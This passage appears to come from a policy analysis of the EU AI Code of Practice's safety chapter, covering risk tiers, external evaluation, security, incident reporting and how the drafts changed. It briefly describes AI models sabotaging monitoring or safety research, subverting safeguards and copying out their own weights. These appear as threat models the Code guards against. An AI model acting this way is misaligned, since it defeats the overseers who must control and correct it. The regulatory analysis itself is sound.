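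This protection only partly addresses the problem Campos had described, that outside testers avoid harsh findings for fear of losing access. A company is not allowed to retaliate against an evaluator whose results it dislikes, but it still selects the evaluators, and it would be hard to prove that it later passed someone over because of an unwelcome publication.

### Similarly safe or safer models

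Large developers often release a model in several sizes at once. Testing each as if it were new would multiply the work without revealing much, so the chapter reduces the duties for a model that is no riskier than one already accepted. Campos gave the example of Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it can put most of its effort into Opus.

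The comparison begins with a "safe reference model". The company must know this model well, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Normally the model has been through the full procedure and the AI Office has its Model Report, but a model that was on the market before the chapter was published on 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference without either.

The new model must then meet three conditions. First, the company foresees no materially different way in which the harm could occur. Second, the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from small increases that do not materially add to the risk. Third, the company knows of no other difference, for example in architecture or safeguards, that would make the new model materially riskier. The company must allow a wide enough margin for measurement error.

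This comparison applies separately to each risk. A new model that is similarly safe on biological weapons but more dangerous in cyberattacks needs external evaluation only for cyberattacks. A new flagship will rarely qualify for the exemption on every risk, because companies usually release a flagship to beat the previous one. The exemption mainly applies to smaller versions of a flagship and modest updates.

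### Risk tiers and the decision to proceed

Commitment 4 covers the decision itself. For each risk, the company must define systemic risk tiers, which are levels of risk based on what a model can do. It can add other measures, such as propensities or risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must outline the safeguards it would need at that higher tier and estimate when it expects its models to pass the highest tier they have reached so far. If tiers do not suit a risk, the company can use other criteria, except for the four specified risks.

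The company sets its own risk tiers. The chapter does not specify a number of deaths, a level of capability or a probability of disaster above which a risk is unacceptable. The company must justify its choices to the AI Office, but no measure requires the Office to approve them before a release.

METR's template shows what measurable tiers might look like, while noting that the Code does not prescribe them:

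| Risk | Sample tier |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | The model solves, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours |
| CBRN | The model significantly raises the chances of non-experts who try to make or use chemical or biological weapons that could kill more than 100 people |
| Loss of control, through automated AI research | The model completes, half the time, realistic machine-learning projects that take human experts at least eight hours, or more than doubles researchers' speed |
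| Loss of control, through sabotage | The model could undermine critical processes inside the AI company, for instance by disabling monitoring or corrupting safety research |
| Harmful manipulation | Left blank |

METR did not explain why it left harmful manipulation blank. Signatories cannot do the same, because harmful manipulation is a specified risk and therefore needs a measurable tier. Hacking and programming tasks can be compared with the time a human takes to complete them, but it is harder to find an equivalent measure for the strategic distortion of a population's beliefs.

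Reaching a tier does not in itself prevent a release. METR's sample tier for cyber offence, for example, comes with safeguards that include monitoring for criminal use and identity checks on customers who want the model's advanced hacking abilities. The company must decide whether the risk is acceptable with such safeguards in place, and whether the overall risk from all sources is acceptable. The chapter does not specify how to add risks up. One framework among METR's examples caps the chance of a language model enabling someone to damage critical infrastructure at 10% a year.

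The decision must include a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the tests underestimated its capabilities, or the safeguards fail. Suppose a tier starts at eight-hour tasks and the company's tests find that a new model can handle five-hour tasks. If users eventually got earlier models to handle tasks 50% longer than the company had measured, the company could treat the new model as capable of 7.5-hour tasks, which is still below the tier. If those tasks were twice as long as measured, the figure would be ten hours and the model would belong in the higher tier. The chapter requires the margin to be "appropriate" and to take such evidence into account, but does not specify its size.

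Under Measure 4.2, a signatory will proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if it can foresee that they soon will not be, it must withhold the model, restrict it or withdraw it from the market, as necessary. It must then add safeguards and assess the risks again before going further. Because the rule covers development and use, it also applies to a powerful model that a company keeps for its own researchers.

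This requirement constrains the company, but the company applies it to itself using its own criteria. Measure 1.3 allows a signatory to update its Framework and does not forbid raising a tier that a new model is about to reach. Fixing the criteria in advance therefore only partly supports CSET's argument that doing so prevents companies from adjusting their tolerance as a release approaches. The company would have to record how and why it made the change and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it, so it could not easily move a threshold without the regulator noticing.

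Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objected more broadly that companies decide what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. This seems too strong for signatories, whose Model Reports must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe how the company decided to proceed, and state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Signatories must also keep track of key decisions in case the AI Office asks. But all of this goes to the regulator, and the public may see little of it.

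### Safeguards and security

Under Commitment 5, companies choose their own safeguards. Examples in the text include filtering the training data, teaching the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what users ask and opening access in stages. Some examples come from research on misaligned models, such as making a model's chain of thought transparent and defending against a model that can subvert its other safeguards. The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, given how the company releases the model. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot rely on monitoring alone, because users can run the model on their own machines.

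Commitment 6, which covers theft and leaks, requires the company to set a "Security Goal" that identifies the attackers it must be able to resist. At a minimum, these include a non-state group roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. The group has major attack infrastructure of its own but no existing access to the company. A company must plan for government intelligence services only if it expects them to attack, given what its models can do.

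At a minimum, signatories must also protect against insiders, which the glossary defines to include AI models as well as disgruntled employees and industrial spies. Signatories must therefore guard against a model that copies its own weights out of the company or sabotages work inside it. They do this by isolating models in closed computing environments and checking training data for tampering. More conventional measures include encryption, background checks and a register of every device that stores the weights. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective if it justifies the change in the Model Report.

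A model is exempt from all of Commitment 6 if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it. As openly available models improve, more of the older closed models will become exempt.

### Responsibility, staff concerns and publication

Commitment 8 divides responsibility for managing risk within a company into four parts: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and assuring the board that it is adequate. One way to comply is to have a board committee oversee risk management and make executives in charge of research or products own the risks they create. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their work and must not also run research or product development. An internal auditor or someone in a similar role gives the board assurance.

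The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identified this measure as the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarification and provided a detailed checklist for it. The commitment also requires the company to provide enough staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible.

The chapter's protection for staff who report risks is weaker than its other requirements. Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote "a healthy risk culture" and lists examples of indicators. These include that staff feel able to raise concerns, and that the company reminds them of its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. Signatories do not directly promise non-retaliation, because it is only an example of an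 indicator. The EU's whistleblower directive still applies separately.

Most of what a company learns through the procedure goes into the Model Report. The report contains the justification for release and the results of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test so that the AI Office can judge the results itself. It describes the principles the company wants the model to follow and includes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation begins. It also outlines how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months. Smaller companies can provide less detail.

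The public gets much less information, because signatories must publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish a Model Report summary for a similarly safe or safer model. CSET criticised this part of the chapter because it makes outside scrutiny much harder. It also lets the company make the first judgement about what is necessary.

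### One model's calendar

Northmere, an invented company, is training a large model called Tern. The table covers Tern from the notification that Article 52 of the Act requires to the aftermath of a theft, and it ignores public holidays.

| Date | What Northmere does | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 18 January 2027 | Learns that Tern's training will exceed 10^25 operations | |
| 1 February 2027 | Notifies the Commission | Within two weeks |
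| 1 March 2027 | Confirms its Framework | Within four weeks of notification, and at least two weeks before release |
| 8 March 2027 | Gives the AI Office the full Framework | Within five business days |
| 6 April 2027 | Opens a public call for external evaluators | 20 business days, as an example |
| 4 May 2027 | Lets the evaluators start | 20 business days, as a typical period |
| 1 June 2027 | Releases Tern and submits the Model Report | By release |
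| 10 September 2027 | Discovers that intruders have copied Tern's weights | |
| 15 September 2027 | Sends a first incident report | Within five days |
| 13 October and 10 November 2027 | Sends further reports | At least every four weeks |
| 26 November 2027 | Resolves the incident | |
| 1 December 2027 | Updates the Model Report | At least every six months |
| 25 January 2028 | Sends the final incident report | Within 60 days of resolution |

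Both Framework deadlines apply, and here the four-week limit comes first. If Northmere had planned to release Tern less than six weeks after notifying the Commission, the two-week limit would have come first. The dates for the evaluators are the latest that would work and leave no time to negotiate contracts or respond to the findings, so a careful company would start earlier.

Northmere could also have released Tern on 1 June and submitted the full Model Report by 22 June, 15 business days later, if the AI Office considered the company to be acting in good faith. Northmere would also have had to send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding and any new developments that change the wider picture of systemic risk. In either case, the Office has no set period to examine the report before customers can use the model.

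The six-monthly update applies only to a company's most capable models. Northmere could skip it if Tern had not changed since the last report, if a more capable model was less than a month away, or if Tern was similarly safe or safer on every identified risk. Some events require an earlier update. If Northmere wanted to give Tern new tools that materially undermined the original case for its release, it would have to complete a new assessment and update the report before making them available. Northmere must also review the Framework at least once a year after the release.

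A serious incident such as the theft is another ground for updating the Model Report. The five-day limit covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases in which a model copies out its own weights. Other incidents have different limits:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

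The deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. Companies have more time to report a death than the theft of a model, so the deadlines do not follow the severity of the harm. The drafters may have set the shortest deadlines for incidents that can keep spreading while the authorities are unaware of them.

The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm, and what the company has done or recommends. A root cause analysis can follow in a later report. The incident counts as resolved when the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm "if possible" and to assess and mitigate the related risks. Northmere may be unable to fully repair the harm from stolen weights, because it cannot recall copies it does not control. Since resolution depends on the company's own measures, the company has some influence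 over when the last 60 days begin.

The theft could also affect other models. Suppose that in July 2027 Northmere had released a smaller version, Tern Mini, without external evaluation because it was similarly safe to Tern. If the stolen copies made Tern's cyber risk unacceptable from 10 September, Tern could no longer serve as the reference model for that risk. Northmere would have until 10 March 2028 to find another reference model or put Tern Mini through the parts of the procedure it had skipped.

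## How the safety provisions changed from draft to draft

The chairs published three drafts before the final chapter: the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in November 2024, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) in December, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in March 2025. Some safety provisions grew stricter over the four texts, and others grew weaker.

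Comparing the drafts cannot show who caused a change. A provision may have disappeared because companies objected, because lawyers found no basis for it in the Act, or because the chairs changed their minds. In December and March the chairs added boxes explaining what they had changed and why. These help, but they give only the reasons the chairs chose to publish. The final text has no such boxes, so the changes made between March and July 2025 are the hardest to interpret.

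The drafts also differed in how complete they were. The chairs kept the November draft short on detail, and in December they warned that some passages might be unchanged only because they had not yet reached them. Some provisions that look stronger in December may therefore only be more complete. The main verb also changed, from "commit to" in most of the December draft to "shall" in March and "will" in the final text. This makes little difference, because all three verbs bind only companies that sign.

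### The four texts side by side

The last column gives the overall direction and notes where a provision moved both ways.

| Provision | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation before release | "Sufficient" independent testing; no listed exemptions | Only if the company cannot show that the model adds no risk to those on the market, or lacks expertise | Required unless the model counts as sufficiently safe | Required for each systemic risk, with two exemptions | Narrowed, then strengthened |
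| Evaluators' access after release | "Meaningful" testing, as appropriate | Legal protection for testers of closed models; access within 30 days as an indicator | Companies must facilitate exploratory testing | Free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Strengthened |
| Duty not to proceed | Framework states when to stop; a cost-benefit analysis can justify going on | Framework states when to stop; going on requires safeguards and reassessment | Direct duty to make the risk acceptable and reassess | Company proceeds only if it has found the risks acceptable | Strengthened |
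| Risk tiers | At least one tier intolerable without safeguards | An unacceptable tier for every identified risk; common scale where possible | Measurable tiers, one of them unacceptable, for listed risks; no common scale | Measurable tiers for the four specified risks, at least one not yet reached | Narrowed |
| Forecasts | When a model will trigger risk indicators | When models will reach each remaining tier | When models will have the capabilities that define each tier | When models will pass the highest tier reached so far | Narrowed |
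| Security standard | Proportionate to the risk | RAND SL3 | At least RAND SL3 or equivalent | Protection against a described group of attackers and against insiders | Added, then largely kept |
| Reassessment and Model Report updates | At least every six months | At least every six months | Re-evaluation after trigger events, with no fixed cycle | Every six months for the most capable models, and after certain events | Narrowed |
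| Framework reviews | Every year | Every six months | Adequacy assessments, followed by updates | At least every year | Strengthened, then back to yearly |
| Incident reporting | Incidents and near-misses; incidents "without undue delay" | Incidents without undue delay; near-misses encouraged | Incidents without undue delay | First report within two to 15 days | Strengthened for incidents, narrowed for near-misses |
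| Staff who report risks | Reporting channels and "appropriate" protection | Main duties under the EU directive, with six indicators | No retaliation against workers who inform the authorities | Non-retaliation as an example of a healthy risk culture | Dropped as a duty |
| Publication | Frameworks and reports, with redactions | The same, or similar documents such as model cards | Information needed to assess or reduce risks | Summaries, only where necessary for that purpose | Narrowed |
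| Relief for small firms | Promised, without details | Lower targets, simpler management structure | Alternatives agreed with the AI Office, shorter Model Reports | Less detailed Model Reports | Added |
| Exemption for similar models | Less thorough testing of very similar models | The same, judged by what most safety researchers would expect | Reuse of results for models derived from a safe one | Fewer duties for any similarly safe or safer model | Exemption widened |
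| Performance indicators | Planned but not written | 49 | None | None | Added, then dropped |

The most important changes mainly made the text stricter on external evaluation and the release decision, and made it weaker on the exemption for similar models and the protection of staff.

### External evaluation

In November the chairs proposed independent testing before release. They listed no exemptions, but asked participants when such testing might be unnecessary or counterproductive.

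The December draft was much weaker. It required a company to use outside assessors for a given risk only if the company could not show that its model posed no more risk than models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. A large developer with its own biologists and security specialists could have avoided outside assessment by showing that a competitor's model was just as risky. In the draft, the chairs explained that developers feared de facto pre-approval and considered the field of outside evaluators too young, while other participants insisted on mandatory testing.

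In March the chairs made outside assessment the default again. Signatories would obtain it for every model "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute on AI and society, criticised much of the March draft but welcomed this change because it made it harder for companies to exempt themselves. Nine days after the draft appeared, the think tank interface (2025) still described mandatory outside assessment as "fiercely contested", but the final text kept it.

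Suppose Northmere, the invented company from the previous section, has good evidence that its model Tern is no more dangerous in biology than a rival's closed model already on sale. Under the December draft, Northmere could have relied on its own biologists. Under the final text, the rival's model can serve as the comparison only if Northmere knows it well, which is unlikely for a closed model. Northmere would have to bring in outside evaluators or show that it had searched for qualified ones and found none.

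That second exception has existed since December, when the chairs required companies to make only a "good faith effort" to find assessors. It may matter a great deal if few qualified assessors are available, since a company could then meet the rule without any outside test.

For testing after release, the December draft included indicators that evaluators should get access within 30 days of asking and be free to publish after a 60-day notice period. Under the final text, the notice period is normally about six weeks, and there is no deadline for granting access.

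### The decision to release a model

The first two drafts required a company to state in its Framework the conditions under which it would stop developing or releasing a model. The November draft let the company continue even if those conditions were met, provided it presented a cost-benefit analysis. The chairs removed that option in December, though they still encouraged companies to consider a model's benefits.

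The March draft added a direct duty to act on unacceptable risks. A company had to take "appropriate steps" to make such a risk acceptable and reassess it before proceeding. For a model already on sale, the suggested steps included withdrawing it, but the company could also "otherwise address the systemic risks", which left room for almost any response. The final rule is the strictest of the four because a company may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

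The criteria behind that decision became less demanding over the same period. In December and March, a company had to define at least one tier of risk it considered unacceptable, particularly without safeguards. The chairs' March example for cyber offence was a model that could fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. The company would need stronger security before a model reached that tier, and the chairs noted that such security did not yet exist. A company with this tier in its Framework would have committed in advance to holding back such a model until someone developed that security.

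The final text requires a company to define a tier that the model has not reached, but not to call any tier unacceptable. This may make little practical difference, because even under the drafts, safeguards could make an "unacceptable" tier acceptable. However, a company no longer has to state in advance which level of capability would be too dangerous without safeguards.

The loss of a common scale probably matters more. The December draft called for tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible. The chairs removed this in March because it conflicted with companies' freedom to define tiers differently. With a common scale, the AI Office could have seen whether one company was releasing models at a level another considered unacceptable. Now it has to work out how the companies' tiers compare.

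The forecasting provisions also became narrower. In March the chairs limited forecasts to capabilities, because they considered outcomes such as widespread economic damage harder to predict. The final text narrowed them further. If a company has four tiers for cyber offence and its models have reached the first, under the December draft it would have estimated when they would reach each of the other three. Under the final text, it estimates only when they will go beyond the first.

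The AI Office also lost time to react. In November the chairs wanted companies to send the AI Office their reports before making the decisions the reports covered, and in the same form they used internally. In December the chairs moved the deadline to the day of release and only encouraged companies to send the report two weeks earlier. They explained that companies had read the original deadline as requiring approval. They dropped the rule about identical reports because it might lead legal departments to demand strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. The final text keeps the release-day deadline but sometimes allows another 15 business days.

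### The exemption for similar models

Every draft includes the idea that a company should not have to repeat all its tests for a nearly identical model. It is hard to define "nearly identical" without exempting models that are more dangerous.

Under the December definition, two models were similar if their design, training, capabilities, safeguards and use matched so closely that "the majority of AI safety researchers" would expect very similar risks. The chairs likewise defined state-of-the-art evaluations as those that most AI safety researchers would count among the best available. If these definitions had survived, the opinion of one profession would have helped decide whether a company was keeping its commitments. The definitions would also have been hard to apply, since nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers or polls them on individual models.

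In March the chairs replaced the December test for similar models with a narrow technical one. A company could reuse earlier results only for a "safely derived" model, made directly from a safe one, for instance by fine-tuning or compressing it. The derived model could not score higher than the original on any benchmark of general capabilities, apart from a negligible margin of error. The chairs asked for critical comments and warned that too broad a definition could "open a big loop-hole". They also changed the definition of state-of-the-art evaluations to one based on industry consensus and AI Office guidance. The final glossary refers instead to the forefront of research.

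The final exemption is broader than the one in the March draft. The new model no longer has to descend from the safe one, and it may score slightly higher on the relevant benchmarks if the increase does not materially add to the risk. Under the March draft, a small model that Northmere trained from scratch could not have counted as safely derived from Tern, but under the final text it could qualify as similarly safe. Northmere would then not need outside evaluation for the risks concerned.

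A good argument for the change is that how a company made a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A fine-tuned version of a safe model can be riskier than a weaker model built separately. The final test measures risk more directly, but it leaves more to the judgement of the company, which selects the benchmarks and decides which increases are too small to matter. Small increases could also add up over successive releases if each new model became the reference for the next. This should be limited by the condition that a reference model has normally been through the full procedure.

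### Protection of staff who report risks

In November the chairs proposed reporting channels and "appropriate" protection for whistleblowers. In December they set out the main duties under the EU's whistleblower directive, such as confirming receipt of a report within seven days and giving feedback within three months. These duties applied to companies with more than 50 employees, and much of this only repeated existing law.

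The March version was shorter. Signatories committed "to not retaliating against any worker" who gave the authorities information about systemic risks, and to telling staff every year about an AI Office mailbox for such reports, if one existed. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the protections had been "seemingly stripped back", which is true of the procedures. But the central promise was in some ways broader than in December, because it applied to companies of any size and covered information about systemic risks whether or not anyone had broken the law.

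The final text contains no such promise. Suppose a Northmere engineer tells the AI Office that the company hid a dangerous test result, and Northmere dismisses the engineer for it. The dismissal would have breached a commitment in the March draft, but under the final text it would be evidence that Northmere lacks a healthy risk culture, which is a much vaguer failing. The engineer might still have a claim under the directive, but would have to pursue it through national law.

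This is the clearest loss in the comparison. The promise may have been removed partly because it was redundant, since the directive already covers reports of breaches of the AI Act. But redundancy does not explain why the chairs kept the promise through three drafts, or why they asked for better protection in the statement they published with the final text. That request also makes it unlikely that they simply changed their minds.

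### Security, updates and publication

The December and March drafts set the minimum security standard at SL3 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from SL1 to SL5 according to the strength of the attackers a company can resist. The final July text does not use the SL3 label but keeps most of the standard. Its description of the attackers a company must at least be able to resist closely follows RAND's own account of those that SL3 is meant to stop.

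The rule on stronger attackers also remained. In December the chairs only encouraged companies to aim for SL4 if they expected attacks by states. In March they required it if a company could reasonably foresee attackers of that strength. The final text still requires a company to prepare for other attackers it expects. It is looser because it exempts models less capable than one that anyone can download, an exemption that does not appear in the security provisions of the three drafts.

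The first two drafts required companies to reassess every released model at least every six months. In March the chairs replaced this fixed cycle with reassessment after trigger events, to avoid unnecessary work. The final text has a six-monthly deadline again, but only for a company's most capable models, and with exceptions. Because developers replace their models quickly, the narrower deadline probably covers most of the cases in which a regular check would find something new.

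The publication requirement, by contrast, became weaker with each draft. The November draft required companies to publish their Frameworks and reports with sensitive parts removed. After developers objected that this was burdensome and went beyond the Act, the chairs accepted model cards, the shorter documents that many companies already publish with a new model. In March they limited publication to what was necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risks. The final text requires only summaries, and only where they are necessary for that purpose.

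Relief for small firms began as a general promise and became a set of specific allowances, while most provisions became less specific. Under the December draft, a small company could put one executive in charge of risk instead of appointing a chief risk officer. Under the March draft, it could agree with the AI Office on another way to meet the scientific standards for testing. These allowances have limited effect as long as few small firms train models above the Act's threshold.

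### The performance indicators

The December draft contained 49 "potential" performance indicators for the safety commitments, about half of them with numerical targets. The chairs described them as preliminary. Many only measured whether a company had done what the text already required, such as describing safeguards for 100% of its risk tiers, so removing those changed little.

Others would have set minimum levels of effort or quality:

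- at least 10% of research hours for exploratory safety research, except at small firms and companies that only release open-source models;
- successful reproduction of half the tests used as evidence for the highest risk tier;
- state-of-the-art methods in 80% of the tests for that tier;
- new testing tools shared with at least five other developers or evaluators, three times over.

In March the chairs removed all of the indicators, mostly because they were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet them without achieving their purpose. For tests of the most serious risks, for example, one indicator would have required companies to spend 75% as many engineering hours on drawing out a model's abilities as on their largest project unrelated to safety. A company could have halved this target by splitting that project into two equal parts, or met it by assigning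 more engineers without learning anything more about the model.

The chairs' objection is convincing for that indicator but weaker for the one on reproduced tests, which would be harder to manipulate and would give the AI Office a figure to compare across companies. The numbers left in the final text are minimum or typical amounts for particular steps, and none commits a company to a share of its research effort.

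### From sixteen commitments to ten

The November draft had 17 main safety measures, and the December draft had 19 safety commitments. The March draft had 16 (European Commission, 2025, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*), and the final text has ten. Most of the drop from 16 to ten is due to reorganisation rather than cuts.

The drop from 19 to 16 came entirely from combining and moving text. The chairs moved the list of risks to an appendix, merged the collection of evidence with risk analysis, and merged the rules on release decisions with those on whether a risk is acceptable.

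Each of the 16 commitments can then be followed into the final text:

| March 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|
| Framework; risk identification; risk analysis; acceptance of risk; safety safeguards; security; Model Reports; allocation of responsibility; incident reporting | Nine separate commitments on the same subjects |
| Documentation; public transparency | Merged into Commitment 10 |
| Assessment throughout the model's life | Part of Commitment 1, on the Framework |
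| Adequacy assessments | Part of Commitment 1, as Framework reviews |
| Independent external assessors | Part of Commitment 3 and its appendix on testing |
| Notifications | Divided between Commitments 1 and 7; the Act itself requires notice that a model has reached the threshold |
| Non-retaliation | No longer a commitment; an example under Commitment 8 |

All but one of the 16 commitments therefore continue in some form as duties. The number of commitments is a poor measure of strictness. External evaluation is still one of the most demanding parts of the text, even though it no longer has its own commitment. Publication is still part of a commitment, but much of its content has been removed.

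### Whether obligations became encouragements

Critics of the March draft argued that it had turned obligations into encouragements. The best-known examples concern copyright. The December draft had a measure headed "Prevent copyright-related overfitting", which meant that a model should not reproduce protected works it was trained on. The March draft only required companies to make "reasonable efforts" to reduce that risk. However, *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, an analysis by the law firm Slaughter and May, found that the March draft kept most of the core of the earlier copyright section.

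Several of the safety provisions became stricter between the December and March drafts, so it is mostly wrong to say that they were weakened. In December, companies were "encouraged to consider" a list of safeguards, such as filtering training data and monitoring use. In March, they had to implement safeguards of this kind where needed to make the risks acceptable. Promoting a healthy risk culture and strengthening security against state-level attackers went from encouragements to commitments. The chairs also required companies to write at least one scenario for each risk, describing how the harm could come about.

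Some duties softened in the same round. The December draft required a company that licensed its model to other businesses, without using it in its own products, to make them test the systems they built with it. Under the March draft, the company had to use its "best efforts" to cooperate with them, and only if it could not otherwise get the information it needed. The March draft also stopped requiring companies to decide in advance how they would respond to serious incidents, because the chairs accepted that real incidents are too complex for that. Nor did companies have to monitor models after retiring them. Most of these changes replaced a fixed method with a more flexible duty but did not make the duty optional.

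The Ada Lovelace Institute was more careful in calling the safeguards "considerably diluted from the first draft". That description fits the provisions on publication and the range of risks, but not those on external evaluation or the duty to act on unacceptable risks. Of the safety provisions, the ban on retaliation against staff best matches the broader claim. It was still a firm commitment in March but became only an example by July, in the one round for which the chairs published no explanation of their changes.

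## The dispute over which risks must be assessed

Under the Safety and Security chapter, companies consider each risk on their list separately, testing the model, bringing in outside evaluators and judging whether the model is safe to release. They do none of this for risks that are not on the list. The list of mandatory risks therefore became one of the most disputed parts of the Code, and the dispute was mainly about discrimination.

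### The list in the four texts

In November 2024 the chairs named six systemic risks. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*, lists them as cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, the automated use of models for AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Mondaq's *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the manipulation entry as covering disinformation and loss of trust in the media.

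In December the chairs reduced the six risks to five by making automated AI research part of "loss of human oversight". They kept discrimination on the list but narrowed it. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* covered only large-scale illegal discrimination that came from a model's own tendencies rather than from deliberate misuse, for instance when many organisations use the model to make important decisions about people.

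The December draft also introduced a second tier of "additional risks for consideration", which included major accidents, privacy infringements, surveillance, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Companies had to consider these risks when they looked for further systemic risks, but did not have to treat them as systemic.

In March 2025 the chairs moved discrimination to this second tier and weakened the tier's name to "other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks".

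| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| CBRN | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Part of loss of oversight | No separate entry | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
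| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory if illegal | Optional | Company must consider it |
| Privacy, child sexual abuse material | Not among the six | Company must consider them | Optional | Company must consider them |

The chairs shared control of the list with the AI Office. In a box in the December draft, the Office pointed out that systemic risk must be defined the same way for every provider, including those that never sign the Code. It suggested that the list might belong in the Office's own guidelines instead. The list stayed in the Code, but the Office had made clear that it thought the regulator should decide what systemic risk means.

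### Why discrimination moved

Google and Microsoft had both asked for this change in confidential papers sent to member states. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, and its German partner LobbyControl obtained the papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* (April 2025) reports that both papers used identical wording to ask that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" be made optional.

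The identical wording is good evidence that the companies coordinated, or that both copied from a third text, such as a trade association's. It is weaker evidence that the companies caused the change, because the chairs could have reached the same view from the Act or heard it from the AI Office's lawyers.

The chairs justified the shorter list in the third draft by writing that the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including data protection law and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. According to CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter from 16 organisations and individuals, supporters of the draft also argued that it would make compliance easier because it followed safety frameworks that many companies already used. This argument is close to what the companies wanted, since it starts from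 their existing practice.

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the chairs to make assessment of harmful manipulation optional too. It argued that manipulation depends mostly on how a company builds a model into a product, that it is hard to measure in the model alone, and that the Act already bans manipulative AI systems. Much the same arguments could be made about discrimination, but the chairs kept manipulation on the mandatory list.

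### What "specific" means

The legal case for the shorter list is that the Act requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" found in the most advanced models. Because much weaker models can also discriminate, the argument goes, discrimination is not specific to those capabilities and so is not a systemic risk under the Act, however harmful it is.

The chairs had not always drawn this conclusion, although the Act did not change between December and March. In December they put specificity first among their considerations for choosing the mandatory risks, but still included discrimination as one of the five.

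Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguished three ways to read the word. Suppose employers use Northmere's model Tern and a much weaker older model to sort job applications, and each model wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants from an ethnic minority. Suppose also that an amateur has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a biological weapon with the older model's help, and a 1 in 100 chance with Tern's.

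| What must be specific to the most advanced models | Biological weapons | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| The type of risk | Not systemic, because the older model poses it too | Not systemic, for the same reason |
| A significantly higher level of risk | Systemic | Not systemic, because both models reject 5% |
| Nothing: the risk only has to come from abilities these models have, even if weaker ones share them | Systemic | Can be systemic |

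Hacker and colleagues preferred a more open rule but concluded that the second reading prevails. The first reading would exclude many of the risks that legislators plainly had in mind. The third fits poorly with Article 51, which ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and computing power. It also fits poorly with the guidelines of July 2025, in which the Commission assumes that these capabilities go beyond ordinary text or image generation. The guidelines came out after the third draft, so they cannot show what the AI Office told the chairs in March.

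Hacker and colleagues reached this conclusion even though they disliked its result, which gives it some weight. They thought the Act was wrong to tie systemic risk to the most advanced models, since an older model in wide use can do serious damage. Even under the second reading, discrimination could count as a systemic risk of Tern if Tern wrongly rejected 15% of the minority applicants while the older model's rate remained 5%.

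### The reply from rights groups

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) published the fullest legal reply to the third draft a week after it appeared, in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). CDT pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights. Recital 110, which explains the definition, also gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples.

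Under the same recital, systemic risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. Thousands of companies may build on one advanced model, and CDT argued that it can then spread a familiar bias much further than a weaker model could. CDT also noted that providers must report serious incidents that breach EU laws protecting fundamental rights. Under the third draft, a provider might therefore have to report discrimination after it happened without having had to assess the risk beforehand.

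CDT also disputed the factual premise. It cited research finding that larger language models understood African American English better than smaller ones did, but could be more prejudiced against its speakers. One finding about one dialect does not show that this pattern is common, but if it is, some discrimination would meet even the second reading of "specific".

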